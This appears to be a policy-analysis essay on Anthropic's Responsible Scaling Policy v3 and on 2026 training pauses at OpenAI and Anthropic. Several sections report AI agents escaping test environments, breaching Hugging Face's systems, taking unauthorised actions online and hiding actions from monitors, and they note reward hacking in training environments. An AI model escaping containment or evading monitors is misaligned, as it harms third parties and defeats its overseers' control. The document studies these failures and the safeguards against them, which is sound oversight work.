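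| Automating or dramatically accelerating the research of large, top-tier teams | Neither states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, gain significant help towards a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves | To lead the industry in reducing risk, without guaranteeing any level of safety |

Anthropic's commitments are weakest for the most dangerous capabilities. It expects to meet the recommendations for basic weapons and sabotage, but does not clearly expect to meet those for novel weapons or automated research. Its 2023 policy would have required it to stop training over such a shortfall. Version 3.0 instead requires it to describe the shortfall and explain why it is continuing.

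Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its announcement calls the roadmap's goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". They include researching unconventional ways to secure model weights and keeping central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it cannot meet them.

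Anthropic has met some of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched the security projects and finished a report on its data retention. It also promised to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty combined. It was only moderately confident of doing so by 1 January 2027, but *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October. The company compared an automated system's results with those of bounties it had run between April and September. This goal was easier to test than most resumption criteria, but Anthropic assessed its own result and would not have had to stop anything if it had missed the goal.

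Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, so the company no longer has to show that the risks are below a fixed level. A large enough benefit could justify a risk that the old policy would have ruled out.

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends its decision to continue partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and say how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also set out the benefits of advancing and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

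This approval rule improves on version 2.0, which did not require either party's consent. But it applies only once Anthropic has called the industry-wide risk high, and in August the company was still rating its misalignment risk as "low".

### The delay that remains

Appendix A of the new policy includes commitments that depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development.

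| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes | A strong argument that Anthropic has contained catastrophic risk, or its belief that it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments for safety | Yes, if its own risk reduction falls short of theirs | Matching theirs |
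| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could also afford | No, but it will make a significant effort to match it | Not applicable |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, without strong safeguards | No | Not applicable |

The last situation follows from what the appendix leaves out. It had not yet arisen, but Anthropic thought it likely and rewrote the policy to prepare for it. Both promises to delay no longer apply if even one competitor at the frontier is reckless.

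When Anthropic leads, it can end a delay either by making a strong argument for safety, which requires good safeguards and evidence that they work, or by no longer believing that it has a significant lead. The second way requires no safety work. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the delay applies, but a change of belief is enough to end it. Anthropic does not define "significant", and no outsider has to agree that the lead has gone.

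A complete halt would also use up the lead that justified it. Suppose Anthropic leads by L months and regards a lead of M months or less as insignificant. If it stops completely while its nearest competitor continues at the same pace, the delay can last at most L − M months. Safeguards that take R months will end the delay only if R is no greater than L − M. If L is four and M is one, any safeguard that takes longer than three months will arrive too late.

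The actual leads seem to be about this size. Dario Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said in the essay that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A few months might be enough to finish a security project, but nobody could count on solving alignment in that time. With gaps this small, Anthropic might also rarely have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

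The appendix can still do some good. A leading developer that spends its lead of a few months on safeguards gives up a commercial advantage without letting anyone else set a more dangerous frontier, which is roughly what supporters of a surgical pause wanted. But it would be misleading to describe the appendix as a promise to stay paused until the model is safe.

### Changes after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four times by July. After readers of version 3.0 asked for clearer language, the company added in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in situations that the appendix does not cover. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to do so, and called the addition a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. That is accurate, because any company may pause when it likes. Employees and critics can quote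 the sentence if Anthropic does not pause, but it includes no conditions that would lead the company to pause.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside review a little by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a risk report and requiring Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, reduced internal access to the reports. Anthropic had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now promised to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest versions with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

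Version 3.4 was probably still in force in mid-November. When Zinner checked Anthropic's policy page around 12 November, the latest dated entry was the August risk report (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic argued that AI safety had become a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe than if the cautious developer had continued.

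This argument works only if competitors are likely to continue and to be less careful than the paused developer. The good that developer was doing at the frontier must also have outweighed the risk its own models added. The history of RSPs suggests that competitors would continue, since no major company had promised to stop whenever another did. It is much harder to show that a company's presence at the frontier does more good than harm, because its progress may make the others hurry.

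Anthropic also said that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models kept landing in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests did not show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

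Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Anthropic thought that one company could not meet the higher levels' security requirements alone. It quoted a RAND report according to which SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The SL5 example is less convincing than it looks. Anthropic now recommends that developers of the most dangerous models have security roughly at SL4, one level lower, but does not promise to reach even that level itself. The company may be right that SL4 is also too hard to achieve alone, but the quotation about SL5 does not show it.

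Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that it could have defined the missing ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. Outsiders noticed at once when Anthropic withdrew the promise, but they might have taken years to notice that the safeguards had been defined too leniently.

### Karnofsky and the incentive not to declare a threshold

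In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic since his 2023 essay, defended the change, speaking for himself. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

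His argument about incentives is better than the one about what the old text allowed. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for months, a company has a strong reason not to declare it, and the evidence is usually ambiguous enough to let it avoid doing so. Suppose staff think there is a 40% chance that a model is over the line. If a declaration leads to a report and some extra monitoring, they may well make one as a precaution. If declaring would lose the company its position in the market, they will look hard for reasons to doubt the tests. Companies might therefore be less honest about danger under an RSP with severe consequences than under one with mild consequences.

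Anthropic's history gives this argument some support. Under the old policy, the company relied mainly on a small survey of its staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a research threshold. But Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model needed them. By then its safeguards were nearly ready, so the decision did not require a long halt.

Karnofsky has identified a real problem, but a company could solve it and keep its commitment to pause by letting an outside organisation decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The people who would lose most from a pause would then no longer interpret the evidence. This would have been difficult but not impossible in 2026. Few outside organisations had the necessary skill and access, but METR had already reviewed unredacted Anthropic reports.

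### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic soon had a chance to declare a threshold met under the new rules. It defines highly capable models by the threshold for automated research, so Appendix A depends on that threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the speed it would have without significant help from AI, as long as automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

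"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. A single year would then have to bring the 81-fold gain of two normal years.

Anthropic had changed this definition twice since February. The original wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, a reading that version 3.1 ruled out. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept overall progress steady while other factors slowed it down. The company wanted to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady trend would not indicate. The explanation is reasonable, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach, and it came only a few months before the company declared that it had met the threshold.

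Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the policy's example, this would mean about a 76-fold gain in a year, while an 81-fold gain counts as doubling. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

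On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows for expectations. Waiting for proof would have been risky, since measurements can only show that research has sped up after the faster research has happened.

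The declaration may have met one of Appendix A's conditions for a delay, that Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. Whether it did depends on when Anthropic expects to develop such a model, and the company did not give a date or say which future models it had in mind. A delay would also require clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

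If Karnofsky is right, a company will declare a threshold more readily when the consequences for it are milder, and Anthropic did declare one based on a forecast. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, so it would also have had legal reasons to disclose what it knew. It made the statement in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reports that trading was due to begin on 19 November and that Anthropic's founders had told investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. This one case cannot show whether the new policy or the law did more to make the company candid.

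### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a promise when keeping it was about to become expensive. In the autumn of 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his complaints about the company. He said it abandoned "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" where Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. He also complained that the company had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it used its models internally.

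Karnofsky is right that the policy had always allowed for changes. But the old footnote applied only when a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards or was about to, and Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic changed the rule before the exception applied, as it had done with its promise to define ASL-4. People who had relied on the old commitment can fairly say that Anthropic withdrew it in circumstances its exception did not cover.

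In its defence, Anthropic acted openly and gave its reasons, and its board had the authority to change the policy. The company had also spent two and a half years meeting the requirements it knew how to meet, but the promise mattered most when it did not know how to meet a requirement.

In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that had been costly for the company, including support for California's SB 53, aggressive filtering of biology questions, a delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discusses the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He agrees that the decisions came at a substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for its principles, but it does little to help predict when the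 company will stop.

### The lost signal and the example to others

By pausing and giving up months of progress, a leading developer could have shown governments that it believed its own warnings. A risk report cannot show this, because anyone can publish a warning. Anthropic had once hoped to use its thresholds in much the same way, as moments to press other companies and governments for action.

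Anthropic came to think that its own uncertainty made for a weak public case. That is true of a case built on test results, but a pause might have persuaded people because of the uncertainty, by showing that the company thought even a possibility of catastrophe was serious enough to stop for. Nobody knows whether it would have, since rivals could also have called the pause a publicity stunt or a cover for technical trouble, and a government keen on competitiveness might have helped them take Anthropic's customers.

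Version 3.0 keeps part of the signal because Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution to those risks is small. In 2023, METR had asked for a blunter statement that the developer's scaling was "no longer safe". Readers now have to search a long report for the equivalent.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI thought the roadmap and risk reports would make the company more transparent, although both still relied largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. On balance, they preferred honesty about constraints to commitments a company would not keep. They worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. They thought its effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how others responded.

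Their worry follows from Anthropic's own view of its influence. The company believes that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If so, weakening its promises could encourage other companies to weaken theirs. OpenAI, at least, did not simply follow Anthropic, and later in 2026 it proposed stricter reviews before each stage of development, though this came after serious incidents with its own models.

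GovAI's preference for honesty is sensible if Anthropic was certain to break its old promise. But a company may keep a difficult promise, partly because breaking it in public would be humiliating. By withdrawing the promise early, Anthropic avoided a possible breach but also gave up whatever pressure the promise would have put on it when the time came to keep it.

Anthropic calls the strategy behind the policy a "race to the top". The company shows that responsible practices are possible and relies on customers, recruits and the press to push competitors towards them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected to this strategy. He argued that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to carry it out, and so induces others to race both for better practices and for more powerful systems. He thought this a poor trade-off because he considered even Anthropic's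 best practices badly inadequate. Someone who thinks those practices would be nearly sufficient if everyone adopted them could reasonably judge the trade-off differently.

He also pointed to Amodei's concession that a company can still race to the top from second or joint first place. Calvin says Anthropic had earlier commented that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's concession is right, a developer that lost its lead by pausing for six months would keep much of the influence that Anthropic fears losing. It could still publish its methods, hire researchers who cared about safety and lobby governments. A pause of several years might put it out of business, so the concession supports short pauses much more strongly than long ones.

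## Pauses made in 2026 and what ended them

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026. In every case, the company itself judged when it was ready to resume.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Stated condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deployment-focused training | The July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Research that OpenAI cleared case by case | None public beforehand | Two weeks |
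| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The same attack, and the finding about Astra | That run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI's work on Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Internal Astra activities that fell short of new security requirements | Astra activities that met them | Meeting the requirements, one activity at a time | From 7 August; varied by activity |
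| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests of OpenAI's own defences by AI agents | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Claude models entered real systems during tests | External tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Other work on unreleased models | None public beforehand | Over by 31 August |
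| Anthropic's riskier training environments | The same incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | None public beforehand | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic's next model | A decision to require a higher standard | Pretraining, the initial stage of training | Work on security and alignment | Satisfaction with progress on safety | At least six weeks, from November |

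### The finding about Astra

OpenAI's August halt of some work on Astra came closest to the pause that the 2023 texts described. After several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and announced this the next day. It then paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of cyber concerns.

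Activities that already met the new requirements could continue. On 18 August a significant number of other activities were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That order makes sense for a developer that can't end the pause without such work.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop it. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether the requirement applies to a model that might be Critical. OpenAI did not settle Astra's status until 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that the model met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never said publicly that Astra was Critical and lacked adequate safeguards, which is the case in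 which the framework most clearly requires a halt.

In the same post, OpenAI specified part of the standard that it had left blank in 2025. Safeguards for such a model must "robustly prevent" attackers from using it against well-defended systems, and they must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. Outsiders learned of these requirements the same day OpenAI said it had met them.

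OpenAI did publish some evidence. When tested with requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Further filters backed up these refusals. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

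These are large improvements, but the strength of a clean result depends on how many tests were run and how realistic they were. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would pass a hundred independent tests without a failure about one time in twenty. If it could recognise the tests, it might pass far more often. OpenAI had not published a pass mark for either test beforehand, so nobody outside the company could say what result would have held Astra back.

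### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's other August pauses were a response to a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which research could resume.

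OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. It first disclosed the pause publicly on 18 August, describing it as already complete.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, and this time it said in advance that it was waiting to assess the behaviour of models in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the run on 28 August. In explaining the restart, OpenAI cited new safety and security requirements for the training environment. It also called Astra its most aligned model to date, but did not connect that result to the restart, so it is hard to know how much the evidence of alignment influenced the decision. Some smaller experimental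 runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The new monitoring included a small-scale conditional pause. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, though up to an hour may pass before anyone stops the model.

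OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. That expense continues after a pause ends, and a company under pressure might be tempted to cut it.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. This criterion is weak because it depends on the company's own confidence, which outsiders cannot test.

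The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI said it resumed training because it had tested its security, made the necessary repairs, and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). For the tests, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways and found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for uses such as logging (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*).

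OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort. Still, the company searched hard for flaws in its own defences and published unflattering results, which is better evidence than a statement of confidence alone.

OpenAI also replaced its short pause with a longer restriction on internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described an "offline world" that would let the company train models without the live internet, with agents using stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted, it did not say what those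 improvements would look like. The condition for ending the restriction is therefore as open as the condition for ending the pause. Replacing the pause with this restriction may be a good trade, since most of the work can continue while one of the most dangerous kinds of access stays closed.

No outside body had to approve the restart, and the public heard about it 22 days later. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

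The September incident also tested the August pauses, since it happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. The improved monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). When OpenAI replayed the July attack with the new monitoring, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

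Containment was less effective. OpenAI had said in August that it was designing its controls so that a single compromised workload could not reach the internet. Either it had not finished that work everywhere or the standard was too low. Either way, the company was partly wrong when it judged itself ready to resume.

### Anthropic's pauses after the July incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of its own tests. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported what the company had stopped in response.

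The developer had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Pausing them is awkward under an RSP because they are supposed to reveal when a model has become too dangerous, and a developer that keeps training while it can't test has less warning. The problem was limited because the internal pause was short, but in this case the tests themselves had become a source of danger.

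External evaluations resumed under practices that Anthropic asked its partners to adopt. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the evaluators check this before each evaluation. The instructions list the targets the model may attack, and a monitor ends the exercise if the model goes beyond them. An auditor could check most of these practices easily, so they would have made good resumption criteria if Anthropic had published them when the pause began.

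Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, for several weeks. During the pause, the company built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. It had resumed most of this training by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better version of the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) likened the pause to OpenAI's, which had become public two weeks earlier.

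In April, Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating, and reinstated each one only after it was fixed. Separately, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave each reassigned team "strict exit criteria" to meet before returning to its usual work. Most teams had met them by early summer. So Anthropic can write and enforce exit criteria, though it did not publish these.

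It acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, and that models went on training in those environments for longer than they should have. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a pause to end without new safeguards if a test was judged to have been too cautious. The dismissed warnings are small-scale evidence that people do make this kind of judgment wrongly.

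Anthropic had not solved the underlying alignment problem when training resumed. In a later assessment of the incidents, it wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had since added tests for the behaviour, but still found the most worrying behaviour hard to identify reliably and called the subject "unsettled science".

### Safety cases before training continues

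OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases on 28 September, while its own training was paused. The proposal would require a developer without adequate safety documentation to stop its frontier training run, even if no test or incident had revealed a danger.

The guidelines concern alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the measures:

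- Developers should clean up training data and tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating.
- They should use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own test environment, and close any gaps that it finds.
- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- A live monitor should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.
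- Developers should track whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, with specific thresholds at which they would block further progress.

The last item is unusually relevant to resumption because, with a blocking threshold, a developer would have to deal with test recognition before continuing. The protection this gives depends on where the developer sets the threshold and whether it can measure recognition accurately.

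The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. OpenAI addressed those later stages in November. It explained that while a model is still in research, the company relies heavily on security and isolation because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" (OpenAI). A developer could therefore have an acceptable safety case for training a model it does not trust, which is reasonable as long as the containment works. So requiring a safety case does not by itself make alignment research a condition for ending a pause, since better isolation might be enough.

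OpenAI says its new requirements slow down its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. It halted that model's rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). This was a delayed release, not a conditional pause, because OpenAI had not said in advance which result would stop the release or what would allow it to resume.

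### Anthropic's delay to its next model

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation "than we had at that time". He said no incident had prompted the delay.

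This delay resembles the 2023 design more than the summer pauses do, because Anthropic stopped before building the more dangerous model and meant to use the time to improve its safeguards. The delay came in the same month that Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, although Amodei gave the higher standard as his reason. In February the company had withdrawn its general promise to pause, so the delay was voluntary, but it was close to what the old policy would have required.

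WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The security work suits a timetable, and Anthropic had already found and repaired more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Alignment is much harder to schedule. Unless the standard requires only improvements that the company already knows how to make, there is a real chance that it will not meet the standard by January. If training starts on time, outsiders will need to see the standard and the evidence to know whether it required more than that.

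A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a single day's price is weak evidence of what investors think of a delay, and they might react differently to one that lasted a year.

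Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. This pause ends after a fixed time rather than when a safety standard is met. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributed the shorter period to competition and investors' demands. Anthropic may lengthen the pause later.

### How the triggers and endings compare

Only the Astra finding began with a capability threshold that the developer had published in advance. Incidents triggered most of the other pauses. Under the 2023 texts, evaluations were supposed to give a warning before anything went wrong, but in July the warning came from an attack on another company.

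OpenAI's threshold could not have prevented that attack. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, the level at which its framework requires development to halt, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI had therefore rated the models that attacked Hugging Face below that level. This supports the old objection that a conditional pause offers no protection against danger that comes before the trigger. The incidents also depended on how the models tended to behave when they met an obstacle, not only on what they could do. Capability evaluations do not measure that behavior, and Anthropic had received no warning from the audits that were supposed to measure it.

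Security work and monitoring ended most of the pauses. Alignment work had its clearest role in an earlier, smaller pause at OpenAI. Before the Hugging Face attack became public, the company had paused internal access to a model it had trained for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and gave users more control. OpenAI then restored limited access.

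The pauses led to safety work, much as supporters of RSPs had hoped, and that work was part of what let the companies continue. But it was mostly work that a company can plan, and nobody had to wait for a scientific discovery. Fortune (2026) notes that both companies partly blamed their training environments for the problem, and that both restarted most of their training before they could say they had fixed it. The pauses therefore offer little evidence about whether a developer would stay paused until someone solved an open problem in alignment.

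Rivals' progress did not prevent these pauses, and neither company publicly cited a competitor as its reason for ending one. This is evidence that at least some voluntary halts are possible despite competition. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was committed to higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development" (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*). But a company that decided against a pause because of its rivals would have little reason to announce it, so the public record mostly contains cases in which competition did not prevent a pause.

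The pauses were also short enough to be manageable. OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day pause in September totaled 25 days, about 7% of a year, and much other work continued. The pauses came after public embarrassment, when customers and governments were watching and continuing as before would have had its own downsides. A long pause over a private test result, with a rival about to release a stronger model, would test a company's commitment far more.

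Amodei's November essay suggests he doesn't want the industry to depend on voluntary decisions for that. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He also wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations they license. Together these would amount to a conditional pause in law, and the developer would no longer be the only judge of when to resume.
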